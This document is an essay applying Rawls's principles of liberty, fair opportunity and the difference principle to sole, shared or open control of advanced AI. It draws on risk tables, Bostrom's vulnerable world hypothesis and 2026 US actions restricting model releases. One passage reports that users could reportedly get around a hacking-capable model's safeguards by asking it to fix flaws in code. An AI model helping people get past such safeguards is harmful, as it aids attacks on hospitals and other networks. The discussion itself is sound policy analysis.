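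The comparison must include what happens if the ruler turns out not to be good. Suppose that under shared control 2 in every 10,000 residents, or 68,000 people, suffer a serious violation of their liberties each year, including violations by hostile majorities and careless officials. Sole control cuts the number to 34,000, or 1 in 10,000, in a normal year. But suppose there is a 0.5% chance each year that the controllers turn the systems against the residents, and that one resident in ten then suffers such a violation. The expected rate under sole control is 0.995 × 0.0001 + 0.005 × 0.1, or about 6 in 10,000, which is three times the rate under shared control. Sole control would protect residents better only if the yearly chance of such abuse were below about 0.1%.

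These numbers are invented, but anyone making the claim honestly needs an estimate of the same kind. The controllers would have to show that something would stop them if they changed their minds, such as a court with its own experts and the power to shut a system down. A few years without abuse would not be enough evidence, since even at a risk of 0.5% a year, there is about a 95% chance that ten years would pass without any.

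They would also have to show that equal restrictions could not protect residents as well. If a bill of rights and an independent court can stop a majority from censoring its critics, residents gain the same protection without giving 1,000 people special power. Under shared control, the controllers could also train the systems to refuse unlawful orders if the legislature required it by law.

Krishnamurthy considers a related argument that giving the rich extra votes could help the poorest. In the example, 10% of a society are rich, 60% are poor and 30% are poorest. One policy gives members of these groups 40, 25 and 20 units of wealth, and another gives them 30, 27 and 18. The poor are a majority and prefer the second policy, which leaves the poorest with less. Extra votes for the rich could let the first policy win. Similarly, controllers might warn that residents with jobs would vote to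 cut the payment the worst off depend on.

That could well happen, but the gain would be in income, so it doesn't help the controllers pass this test. Krishnamurthy would address this by narrowing wealth gaps so that no group could profit at the expense of the poorest. A constitution could also set a minimum payment that no majority could reduce.

### The claim that citizens have approved

The controllers might win a referendum with 70% of the vote, or point out that 300 million residents use their systems every day. Such approval is at most evidence of what people with less power would reasonably accept, which is the standard in Rawls's test. Estlund's point about insults also applies here. If a fair arrangement remains just when badly informed people refuse it, their approval does not make an unfair one just.

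Some people are content with less power, such as members of a lower caste who believe that God has given each person a place. Rawls's response is that such contentment rests on false beliefs, which Krishnamurthy finds unsatisfying because it amounts to dismissing people's religion. She replies instead that citizens who value themselves properly want to use their own judgment about justice. But this assumes an ideal of citizenship that a contented resident might reject. It is more useful to ask how the residents came to approve of having less power, and whether they could have said no.

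The more likely residents are to approve a bad arrangement, the less their approval in a referendum shows that the arrangement is good. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that sole control of advanced AI protects residents' liberties. If it does, the controllers have a 95% chance of winning the referendum. If it does not, they still have a 90% chance, because most residents get their news and advice from the controllers' systems. By Bayes' rule, a yes vote raises the observer's estimate only to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%. If residents had independent sources of information, the controllers might have only a 20% chance of winning approval for a bad arrangement, and a yes vote would raise the estimate to about 83%.

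Mass use of a product is even weaker evidence that people accept having less political power. A resident who files her taxes with the controllers' AI shows that she prefers it to filling in the forms by hand, but she might still vote to replace the controllers if she could. If there is no other supplier, she can express disapproval only by giving up something she needs. She also can't use the AI for her taxes while refusing to let its owners decide what the police do with it.

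Consulting users would be better than counting them. Krishnamurthy imagines an all-male government that must listen to women, take their objections seriously and change its policies where necessary. The women would have some influence and might come to see the laws as partly their own, but less than if they had an equal vote. A controller who surveyed residents and followed most of their suggestions would be in the same position as that government.

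A referendum would be good evidence only if residents had information that the controllers did not select and opponents had AI as capable as the controllers' own. The ballot would also have to offer shared control, because a choice between sole control and no payment would show only that people need money. A single vote would not be enough. Rawls says that plebiscites held when it suits those in office cannot replace regular elections, and people who were children at the time of the vote would have had no say. The country would have to repeat the vote at fixed intervals and keep the staff and equipment to run the systems if the result changed. If voters could take back control at each vote without losing their income, the arrangement would be closer to shared control than to sole control.

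## Testing the claim that danger justifies fewer liberties

Some defenders of concentrated AI control appeal to safety instead of income. They argue that if everyone can use the most capable systems, someone will eventually build a weapon with them or lose control of them, so a small group must decide who gets access. A Rawlsian can't dismiss this argument as an offer to trade liberty for money, because a catastrophe could destroy the basic liberties too. Rawls allows two departures from equal liberty, one for societies that cannot yet establish the basic liberties and one for cases where limiting a liberty protects the liberties as a whole.

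### Reasonably favorable conditions

Rawls puts liberty first only under reasonably favorable conditions, which depend mainly on a society's culture, its traditions and skills in running institutions, and a modest level of wealth. A country that has just come out of a civil war may have armed groups in half its towns, few judges and no voter rolls. It could justly postpone elections while it trained judges and drew up the rolls, but not for the sake of faster economic growth.

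Political will is not one of the conditions for the priority of liberty, and Rawls calls its existence "a different question entirely". If it were one, rulers could escape that priority by opposing it. A council in a country with working courts and complete voter rolls could refuse to hold elections and cite its own unwillingness as the reason it was exempt. Where the will is missing, Rawls thinks part of the political task is to build it.

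The country in the running example is clearly rich enough. The skills Rawls has in mind are those of running elections, courts and a free press, so a defender of sole control cannot rely on the claim that the country's legislators lack the skill to govern AI. Legislators who do not understand a model can also hire people who do.

AI could still push a country below the threshold. If AI-driven attacks shut down its power grid and wiped its voter rolls, the country might be unable to hold an election for months. The government could then limit liberties, but only as far as necessary to restore them.

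### The constitutional crisis rule

Rawls allows a society with favorable conditions to restrict the content of a basic liberty only if doing so is "necessary to prevent a greater and more significant loss" to the basic liberties. He reaches this rule by criticizing the US Supreme Court, and his main example is speech that advocates revolution.

In *Schenck* (1919), Justice Holmes asked whether a speaker's words created a "clear and present danger". The Court soon relied on that case to uphold the ten-year sentence of Eugene Debs, a socialist candidate for president, for a speech against the war. Justice Brandeis later added that the danger must be so immediate that there is no time to answer the speech with more speech. But in *Dennis* (1951) the Court adopted a formula from Judge Learned Hand, which weighs the gravity of the evil, discounted by its improbability, against the invasion of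 free speech. Rawls objects that this formula makes political speech one more item in a calculation of social advantage.

Hand's formula would permit much censorship about AI because the possible harm is so large. Suppose a disaster would kill all 340 million residents, and a newspaper article about a model's weaknesses raises the chance of that disaster by one in a million. The expected loss is 340 lives, enough to justify banning the article. Since nobody can show that the true figure is lower, a government could ban almost any detailed reporting on AI.

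Rawls asks instead whether there is a constitutional crisis, meaning that free institutions cannot work or take the steps needed to preserve themselves. Neither a war nor a threat to the state's existence is enough. The United States held elections during its Civil War, and Rawls concludes that if there was no such crisis then, there has been none in American history. He also imagines a democracy that faces a hostile, nuclear-armed autocracy and decides to give up its own nuclear weapons on moral grounds. The decision could be very dangerous, but citizens must be free to debate it. By the same reasoning, residents may campaign for open release of the most capable AI, however dangerous that would be.

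Rawls states the rule for political speech. Ending elections needs at least as strong a justification as banning a pamphlet, because it suspends more of democracy.

The weak point is the line between an emergency and a constitutional crisis, because Rawls admits that he has no systematic account of it and relies on historical cases, which an AI emergency might not resemble. The need to act quickly is a good reason to delegate a power, but not to give it away permanently. A legislature that needs three weeks to pass a law cannot stop an attack that is over in an hour, but it can authorize an official in advance to shut down a system for a week and then explain the decision to the legislature.

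### A checklist for limits based on danger

Rawls's account supports five conditions for limiting a basic liberty because AI is dangerous:

1. The danger threatens basic liberties or their fair value, not only wealth or convenience.
2. The evidence is public. Rawls says it is not enough for those in authority to announce a grave danger and claim to be dealing with it.
3. No milder measure would prevent the harm.
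4. The limit falls on everyone alike. A standing inequality of votes would need the separate defense that the previous section examined.
5. The limit ends on stated terms. Rawls requires only that a suspension be more or less temporary, but without stated terms citizens cannot tell whether it is.

A limit has to meet all five conditions only if it affects a basic liberty. A law that stops a company from selling a dangerous model does not affect one, so it needs only ordinary good reasons. A limit on publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, is a harder case. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include protections for speech either way. Taking away residents' say over AI plainly affects the political liberties or their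 fair value, so sole control has to meet all five conditions.

### What the risk figures support

In the running example, moving from open release to shared control lowers the ten-year risk of a catastrophe by 19.5 percentage points, from 33.5% to 14.0%. Moving from shared to sole control lowers it by less than 5 more percentage points.

Ruling out open release also restricts liberty much less than moving from shared to sole control does. Developers may no longer publish their most capable models, but residents keep their votes and, through the legislature, their say over AI. Moving to sole control takes that say from everyone except 1,000 people. Wrongly allowing open release would be hard to undo because, as Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights.

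If the gap in risk between sole and shared control is real, it is large. In a country of 340 million, a difference of half a percentage point in the annual risk of a catastrophe that would kill everyone means 1.7 million expected deaths a year. But nobody can estimate the risk from AI that precisely, and modest changes to the estimates can close the gap or make it much wider.

| Chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years | Sole control | Shared control | Open release |
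|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimates | 9.6% | 14.0% | 33.5% |
| Shared control is as careful as sole control (1% a year) | 9.6% | 9.6% | 33.5% |
| Controllers might turn the AI on residents (a further 0.5% a year) | 14.0% | 14.0% | 33.5% |
| Shared control is slow and leaks secrets (3% a year) | 9.6% | 26.3% | 33.5% |
| Open release also helps defenders (2% a year) | 9.6% | 14.0% | 18.3% |

The third row also counts an attack by the controllers on residents' liberties as a catastrophe, using the 0.5% from the previous section. Including such attacks cancels the whole safety advantage of sole control. Open release is worst in every row, though it would not be if its yearly risk fell below that of shared control.

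The fourth row should worry supporters of shared control most. If elected bodies are slow and prone to leaks, sole control prevents a catastrophe in about one decade out of six. Defenders of sole control would still have to show that the legislature could not fix the leaks. Putting 1% of the payments toward security and testing would provide $136 billion a year, at a cost of $400 per resident.

Ending elections fails the checklist even on those figures, because sole control carries the same 1% risk with elections as without them. Sole control with elections is easier to defend, but it gives 1,000 people a power that everyone else lacks, and it has no end date. The risk is 1% every year, or about 39.5% over 50 years, so an argument from danger that justifies sole control this year would justify it equally well in any other year. Defenders would have a much better case for sole control that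 lasted three years while the legislature trained its own staff, then passed to the legislature on a fixed date.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 vulnerable world hypothesis gives defenders of central control a stronger argument. Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and gray ones, which are mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. Nuclear bombs would have been a black ball if physics had allowed anyone to make one from common materials.

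Bostrom describes a present condition in which states have limited means of stopping individuals before they act, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would cause mass destruction. He hypothesizes that some level of technology will almost certainly devastate civilization unless the world leaves this condition.

Very few malicious people would be enough to make a successful attack likely. If one resident in a million wanted to use such a weapon, a country of 340 million would have 340 of them. If each had an independent 1% chance of succeeding in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.99³⁴⁰, or about 97%. Elections and a free press would not stop them. Bostrom's remedies are effective global governance and much stronger preventive policing, which might require constant surveillance of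 everyone. He recognizes that both could make tyranny more likely.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that it might help to favor ways of developing AI that give one actor a decisive advantage. If cooperation failed, that actor could use its advantage to "stabilize the world," for instance by watching for attempts to misuse a dangerous technology and intercepting them. They mention this option alongside slower work on international cooperation.

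This argument meets the checklist's first condition, since a weapon that anyone can build threatens everyone's liberties. It might even describe a constitutional crisis, if institutions that act after a crime cannot protect themselves from one that destroys them. But the hypothesis is about what a black ball would require, and it does not show that AI is one. Rawls wants an argument from "the specific nature of the present situation". Such an argument could cite a test in which ordinary users of a model made real progress toward a weapon.

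If someone produced that evidence, it would justify a strong power to prevent misuse, but elected officials could hold that power. An elected legislature can pay for inspectors, track large purchases of computing equipment and ban the release of certain models. Surveillance would raise further questions about the liberty of the person, whoever ran it. Putting AI in fewer hands reduces the chance that one of its users is a mass murderer. But if one group runs every system, a single mistake can affect them all at once, and no outsider has the means to catch it.

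Restricting access can also weaken defenses. A model that finds software flaws can help a hospital repair its network as well as help a criminal break into it. Restrictions in one country do little if people can get an equally capable model from another. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk intelligence company RANE, warns that US limits could help Chinese developers sell competing models abroad.

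Governments and AI companies have so far supported much weaker powers than Bostrom's argument might justify. In May 2025 the Trump administration rescinded a rule that would have placed model weights under export controls, saying it stifled innovation. A year later the administration began seeking early access to the most capable models. Anthropic wants the government's power to block unsafe releases to come from a statute, and such a power is compatible with shared control.

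### How the US government has controlled model releases

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. On June 2 President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their cyber capabilities. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, which the government helps choose. The order describes this framework as voluntary, and one clause rules out reading the order as authority for mandatory licensing.

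Ten days later the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. To comply, the company shut off both models for every customer. The ban lasted 18 days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted it after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

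At the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI objected to this process becoming "the long-term default". In July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to licensing that Congress has not authorized. The Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, had reached much the same conclusion by June 26 in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

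The administration completed the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* which models it covered, who had seen it and whether companies could share models with foreign governments. A nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project, sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

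### Judging the US system by the checklist

A company has no basic liberty to sell a hacking tool, so the government did not need a constitutional crisis to justify pausing one for 18 days. But a president who can decide who gets the best AI, and when, can also influence politics. The Center for American Progress gives the example of an administration that secretly names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. The James Madison Institute, another think tank, warns that officials who can block a company's revenue can demand concessions, including limits on speech. These possible uses are the reason to apply the checklist, because they affect basic liberties.

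The record is unclear on the first condition. Attacks on hospitals and power companies can endanger people's lives, and so their liberties. But according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter to the company contained no details of the national security concern. Anthropic believed the concern was that people could get around the model's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws.

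The system fails the test of public evidence. Anthropic received only verbal evidence, and the public received none. Officials have good reason to keep the hacking tests secret, since attackers could learn from them, but that doesn't justify hiding the rules for deciding which models need review.

It is harder to say whether a milder measure would have worked, and outsiders cannot settle the question without the evidence. Anthropic wrote that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. If so, banning two models removed little danger. And since extra safeguards were enough to end the ban, the government could perhaps have asked for them first. But Anthropic had an interest in saying that its model was safe, and officials may have thought they could not leave it running while they negotiated.

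The limits were unequal. The ban named one company's models. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the regulation the Commerce Department cited concerns military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, yet the ban covered nearly all foreigners. In August, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported a plan to exempt lower-cost open models from the framework's reviews. That could be fair if those models are less dangerous, but developers who have not seen the rules can't check whether they support the exemption. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that large companies had read the framework while open-source developers had largely been left out.

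Both restrictions ended within weeks, which counts in the government's favor. But it had not said publicly what would end them, so the next company to face a ban will not know how to get it lifted. The people who test the models may also be losing their independence. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the federal AI testing center, a supposedly independent part of the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

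The president's power still falls far short of sole control. Voters can replace the president, Congress can change the law, and a company affected by the June ban sued within two weeks. Its case has some legal support. The legal journal Just Security argues that a mandatory permit system would need a basis in statute. The Harvard Law Review essay finds the ban's legal basis novel and uncertain, partly because someone who sends a question to a model never sees the underlying technology.

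The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model quickly, and thinks the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to impose such restrictions, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Such a law could meet the conditions on evidence and duration. To meet the condition of equal treatment, it would also need public rules on who can become a trusted partner, so that no president could give one party's campaign a better AI than the other's.

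## Testing who can reach the posts that control AI

Even if sole control with elections had passed every test of liberty, Rawls would still ask how the 1,000 controllers got their posts, and whether an equally able child from a poor family could have got one instead. The $60,000 payment would not make up for unfair access to these posts, because fair equality of opportunity also ranks above the difference principle.

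### Formal and fair opportunity

Formal equality of opportunity, or "careers open to talents", requires that anyone may apply for a desirable post and that the best-qualified applicant gets it. This is a weak requirement. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity* points out, even an autocracy could meet it by inviting applications for the post of autocrat and choosing the applicant most fit to rule that way. Those who control advanced AI would also meet it if they advertised their vacancies and hired on merit.

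Rawls also asks how people became qualified. Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2021), in *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity*, illustrate this point with an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams. Any child in a certain society may compete to become a warrior, but only warriors' children get enough food and training to win. The paper also describes how winners gain experience that helps them win the next contest, so an early advantage grows. Under sole control, only people inside the controlling group would work on the most capable systems, so ten years later an honest selection panel might find no qualified outsider.

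Fair equality of opportunity gives equally talented and willing people the same prospects, whatever their class, usually through good schools and inheritance taxes. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 people who control advanced AI grew up in the richest tenth of families. That tenth has 34 million members, so about 1 in 57,000 of them holds a post, compared with 1 in 765,000 of everyone else. Unless people from the richest tenth are 13.5 times as likely to have the necessary talent and willingness, the arrangement violates the principle, even if the selectors never asked about anyone's parents.

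### Why opportunity ranks above income

In section 14 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls concedes that excluding some groups from certain posts might make everyone richer, since the restricted posts might still attract able people and get better work out of them. He forbids the exclusion anyway, because those kept out lose pay, prestige and also "the realization of self" that comes from doing a responsible job with skill and devotion, which he calls "one of the main forms of human good".

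Rawls allows an inequality of opportunity only if it enlarges the opportunities of the people who have less. Edmund Burke and Hegel defended a hereditary ruling class by arguing that families raised to govern would govern better for everyone. Rawls answers that a general benefit is not enough. They would have to show that abolishing the privilege would, in the long run, leave the people outside it with even fewer opportunities.

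The controllers could argue that their AI might give every poor child an excellent tutor, so that more of them became doctors, engineers and judges. Rawls compares the whole range of desirable alternatives open to people, so these gains could in principle make up for being shut out of the control posts. But the legislature could order the same tutoring under shared control. Residents could also spend part of their extra $20,000 on schooling, but schooling alone doesn't increase the number of responsible jobs. If AI did most of the work, few such jobs might remain, and the control posts would be a larger share of them.

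### How people reach the control posts

Five kinds of post carry most of the power over advanced AI, and people reach them in different ways.

| Post | How people get it | When it falls vacant |
|---|---|---|
| Founder with special voting shares | By starting the company | Rarely, if ever |
| Board member or trustee | Shareholders, trustees or a parent body choose them | At the end of a term, or when those who chose them want a change |
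| Head of research | The company's leaders appoint them | When those leaders decide |
| Author of the rules for model behavior | The company hires them | Through ordinary staff turnover |
| Official with power over releases | The president nominates them and the Senate confirms them | Often when the president changes |

Founder control is the least open. Anthropic's seven founders hold shares that let them outvote all other shareholders, and those shares were never open to applicants. As of 2025, Mark Zuckerberg held a majority of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together held a majority at Google's parent company. An outsider who wants a post like theirs has to start a rival company. Anthropic's founders did that after working at OpenAI, so it is possible, but it takes the right colleagues and investors willing to risk enormous sums.

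Boards and trusts have vacancies, but insiders often choose who fills them. Under rules that Anthropic published in 2023, members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. People who choose their own colleagues may choose well, but they tend to pick people they already know. The research and rule-writing posts come closer to careers open to talents, because companies compete for skilled staff. But these employees answer to the people in the less open posts.

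The two officials who mattered most in 2026 were the director of the National Security Agency, who decides which models the voluntary framework covers, and the commerce secretary, whose department imposed the June ban on two Anthropic models. Neither post is filled by open competition, though new people do take over both. The ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, which shows how nationality can limit a career.

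Public biographies show that one of Anthropic's seven founders is a woman, at least three have doctorates in physics, and another, Chris Olah, has no university degree. Olah comes from Canada and Jack Clark from Britain. At the November share price, each founder's holding was worth about $21 billion before any gifts. These facts don't show whether the posts were fairly open. The founders' wealth came mostly from the company, so it doesn't show how rich their parents were. US securities rules require companies to describe their directors' business experience but not their family backgrounds, so the filings usually omit class of origin, which matters most to Rawls's principle.

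The figure for women is also hard to interpret because it depends on who is able and willing to found such a company. If half of those people were women, a random group of seven would include at most one woman about 6% of the time. If a fifth were women, it would happen about 58% of the time. The unfairness may therefore lie in how the pool formed. Shiffrin (2004), in *Race, Labor, and the Fair Equality of Opportunity Principle*, notes that Rawls's principle rules out discrimination in employment, although he wrote it mainly with class in mind. The philosopher Richard Arneson thinks it misses a subtler wrong. If a society teaches girls that some careers are unladylike, equally ambitious men and women may have equal prospects in those careers, but few women will have the ambition to pursue them. *In Defense of Rawlsian Fair Equality of Opportunity* replies that Rawls cares about the basic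 structure partly because it shapes people's aspirations. On this reading, a country that steered girls away from computing would fail the test even if its companies hired fairly.

### Posts that never fall vacant

A contest could be fair and still happen only once. Suppose the country chooses its 1,000 controllers by an open examination, after excellent schooling for all, and then lets them keep their posts for life and name their heirs. A girl who was 12 at the time may grow up to be as talented and willing as any of them, but she has no chance of a post.

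A defender could fairly reply that Rawls's principle, as worded, compares people from different social classes, and that being born too late is not a class. But Rawls's reason for the principle applies to the girl as much as to someone excluded for being poor. Once the controllers name their heirs, the timing of the contest also creates a class difference, because only some children inherit a chance of control.

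Long tenure alone does not close a post. US federal judges may serve for life, but there are many of them and vacancies keep arising. A permanent technological advantage would restrict access more than life tenure does. If no newcomer could ever catch up with the controllers' systems, people could no longer gain control by leaving to start a rival company. They would need an invitation from those already in control.

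Fixed terms would let many more qualified people control AI. Suppose 21,000 people are competent to do the job, including the 1,000 controllers. If the controllers keep their posts permanently, the other 20,000 never serve. With single five-year terms, 200 posts would open each year, or 8,000 over 40 years. If the pool stayed the same, about 38% of it would serve at some point. Staggering the terms could keep 800 experienced controllers in place each year.

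Terms would not be enough if only insiders could learn the work. The country would also need training posts, and researchers outside the group would need access to the systems. Other methods of selection have their own difficulties:

- **Election** lets residents choose controllers for their aims as well as their skill, but rich candidates have an advantage unless the political liberties keep their fair value.
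- **Choice by lot** normally violates even formal equality of opportunity, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, because it ignores merit. It is acceptable if the candidates are equally qualified or if telling them apart would cost too much. A lottery among people who had passed a demanding examination might qualify, while a lottery among all residents would not.
- **Rotation** gives more people a turn at the cost of some efficiency. Shiffrin quotes a worker at the Cheese Board Collective, a cooperative bakery, who loves that many members get to make the dough even though some are better at it. Shiffrin would not extend this to brain surgery. Running a frontier model may be more like surgery, but sitting on a board that decides what the model is for requires less specialized skill.

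### Whether the principle overrates careers

Maya is a gifted engineer from a poor family, and Carl has few skills that anyone will pay for. Each receives $60,000 a year from the controllers. If opening the control posts meant moving to shared control, Carl would lose $20,000 a year so that Maya could compete for a job he will never get. He might reasonably ask why her career matters more than his income.

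Arneson's main objection is that satisfying and responsible work is not "a justice goal that trumps all other justice values" (Arneson 1999, quoted in Taylor 2004, *Self-Realization and the Priority of Fair Equality of Opportunity*). People disagree about what makes life good, and many would rather have more money than such work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that fair equality of opportunity can favor people who are already better off. In its example, a woman loses a promotion because of her sex and race, in a society whose unregulated labor market and high taxes do the most for the worst off. Enforcing equal opportunity would help her but leave someone with less talent and less money worse off. The entry suggests that people who still side with the woman believe, perhaps without noticing, that talent deserves a reward. *Four Conceptions of Equal Opportunity* (Arneson 2018)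 suggests treating equal opportunity only as a means to other goals of justice.

Rawls came to doubt the ranking. In a late footnote that Taylor quotes, he wrote, "At present I do not know what is best here." Taylor still tries to supply the defense Rawls never gave. People enjoy using their abilities, and enjoy it more as those abilities grow, which Rawls calls the Aristotelian Principle. They also specialize, like the musicians in Rawls's orchestra, and jobs matter more than hobbies because they take up most of people's time and provide their living. Taylor argues that once people have met their basic needs, more consumption cannot replace this growth in skill. Loi (2013) summarizes the argument as saying that self-realization through work then becomes infinitely more important than any further benefit to the worst off.

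Arneson objects that people want different things. Taylor replies that developing one's abilities is part of autonomy, because it requires the discipline to resist boredom, fear and the wish for immediate pleasure. But Carl could develop his abilities without a job, by becoming a superb gardener or chess player on his $60,000. Taylor's case for jobs depends on the fact that jobs take up most of people's lives and pay for their living, and neither might be true in an AI economy that supports everyone. His argument would then support protecting training and free time at least as strongly as careers.

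Shiffrin goes further than Taylor by suggesting that fair opportunity may deserve the same rank as the basic liberties, but she assumes less, since she does not claim that everyone finds fulfillment at work. She argues that work occupies much of a person's time, often serves aims they support or despise, and is a common way to contribute to society, so it makes sense to protect access to it before knowing what one will want. She answers Arneson that some people also care more about money than about civil liberties, yet Rawls still puts those liberties first. The parties in the original position want to leave people room to change their minds, rather than guess at fixed tastes.

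This is a good reply to the claim that tastes differ. It is a weaker reply to Carl, who may accept that Maya's opportunity is valuable and still doubt that it should outrank any amount of his income. An economy with little paid work would also weaken some of Shiffrin's reasons, but not her point that people care about access to positions of power.

### Posts that carry power over others

Carl has a stake in who controls AI that he doesn't have in Maya's career as an ordinary engineer. He can still drive across bridges designed by a closed profession, but a closed group that decides how the police may use AI governs him, and its members may know little about lives like his. He therefore has his own reason to want the posts that control AI open to people from every class, even if he never applies for one.

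*In Defense of Rawlsian Fair Equality of Opportunity* gives the Rawlsian version of this reason, basing fair opportunity on equal citizenship instead of fulfillment at work. Without fair equality of opportunity, a society could satisfy Rawls's concern for the poor through noblesse oblige, with a privileged class looking after everyone else. The controllers' payment fits that description well. The paper also answers the charge about rewarding talent. Giving the most suitable person a post does not mean paying them more for their talent, because the difference principle still governs pay.

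Arneson's objection is therefore weaker for control posts than for most careers. Rawls's own argument from self-realization does little to weaken it, because with 1,000 posts for 340 million people, hardly anyone could find fulfillment in one. The holders' power over everyone else is a better reason to give the objection less weight. That power is also a reason to remove bad controllers and limit what good ones may do, neither of which follows from a fair competition for the posts.

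The cost to Carl may also be much smaller than $20,000. Nothing in the running example makes the payment depend on which 1,000 people are the controllers. The country could leave all decisions about AI to the group but replace its members every five years through an open competition. Spending $10 billion a year on scholarships, training and selection would cost each resident about $29. This version of sole control could pass the test of fair opportunity, but it would still fail the test of fair value because its members would have far too much political influence. Shared control would fail the test of fair opportunity if the legislature hired everyone who ran the systems from a few expensive universities, for the same reason that a closed group of founders would fail it.

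## Measuring the position of the worst off

Suppose that sole control with elections had passed every test so far, so that the political liberties kept their fair value and people from every class had a fair chance at the controlling posts. Rawls would then compare how the worst off fare under each arrangement. Their income is highest under sole control, at $60,000 a year, compared with $40,000 under shared control and $30,000 under open release. But the difference principle also covers other goods, and the worst off do badly on those under sole control.

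### What counts besides income

To apply the principle, a society estimates what a typical member of the worst-off group can expect over a lifetime under each feasible arrangement, and chooses the one where this expectation is highest. The comparison leaves out liberties and fair opportunity, because the earlier tests have secured them for everyone. The goods that can still be unequal are income and wealth, the powers of office and the social bases of self-respect.

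Rawls counts the powers of office among the primary goods because they "give scope to various self-governing and social capacities of the self". A nurse who runs a hospital ward decides who works which night, listens to complaints and finds out whether her decisions were good. If software took over those decisions, she would lose some of that scope even if the hospital kept paying her the same salary.

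The 1981 lecture defines the social bases of self-respect as the aspects of basic institutions that citizens normally need to have "a lively sense of their own worth as persons", to develop and exercise their moral powers, and to pursue their aims with self-confidence. Because the definition concerns institutions rather than feelings, residents' cheerfulness or envy of the rich does not affect how an arrangement scores. It matters more whether residents have a legal right to their payment or receive it at the controllers' discretion. It also matters whether a resident whose benefits an AI system has stopped can demand an explanation from someone obliged to give one.

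The philosopher Samuel Freeman (2024) notes that the difference principle applies to property in productive assets. The rules that let 1,000 people hold the AI systems must therefore themselves do the most for the worst off, and taxing the resulting income may not be enough.

### Whether money can replace power

Samuel Arnold argues in *The difference principle at work* (2012) that counting the powers of office makes the difference principle favor democratic workplaces. If managers make every decision, higher wages give the workers at the bottom more income but no more power. Letting these workers elect part of the board, or set their own schedules, gives them power and probably standing too. They may be better off overall even if the firm earns a little less.

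O'Neill (2008), in *Three Rawlsian Routes towards Economic Democracy*, explains that a government can redistribute income after a firm has earned it, but can redistribute power only by changing who makes the decisions while the work is going on. Later payments may even lower the recipients' standing. O'Neill wants governments to experiment with stronger unions, more discretion for individual workers, and codetermination, in which workers share in running the firm. He does not conclude that every firm should give each worker one vote, which might be inefficient.

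Rawls was less sure. Mill had predicted that worker-managed firms would gradually replace capitalist ones because people would prefer to work in them, even for lower wages. Since this had not happened, Rawls wondered whether Mill was wrong about what people want or whether these firms had never had a fair chance. He wrote, in a passage O'Neill quotes, "I have no idea of the answers".

Workplace democracy would do little for the worst off in the running example, because they live entirely on the payment and have no workplace. Arnold's reasoning would still apply to the systems that govern their lives. Under shared control, the legislature could let patients elect some of the people who decide how a clinic uses AI, or give benefit claimants seats on the board that oversees the benefits software. Under sole control, the controllers could set up similar panels but would not have to follow their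 decisions.

These arguments establish that power counts, but not that money could never make up for its absence. The powers of office do not have the priority of the basic liberties. Once a society combines power and income in a single measure of how people fare, a large enough payment can outweigh a lack of power. Controllers may then offer people money in place of power, although the priority of liberty forbids such an offer for the vote.

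### The index problem

Adding the goods together requires an index, a single number that combines them. In *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, the economist Kenneth Arrow (1973) doubted that Rawls could supply one. Rawls had introduced primary goods partly to avoid comparing how satisfied people are. Measured by primary goods, a man content with water and soy flour and a man desperate without fine claret and plovers' eggs are equally well off if their incomes are equal. Arrow replied that with more than one primary good, weighing the goods against one another is in principle as difficult as comparing satisfaction. He also mentioned a man with hemophilia who needed about $4,000 of treatment a year. Equal income would not make him as well off as a healthy person, and adding health to the list would require another weight.

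Gibbard (1979), in *Disparate Goods and Rawls' Difference Principle*, agreed that Rawls gives no adequate directions for building the index. He proposed a version of the principle that replaces the index with a partial ordering of people's prospects for opportunities. A partial ordering can leave some pairs unranked. For instance, a society might count one arrangement as better for the worst off only if it gives them at least as much of every good and more of some. Sole control gives them more income than shared control but less power, so neither would rank above the other. This avoids an arbitrary weight but leaves the choice between the two arrangements open.

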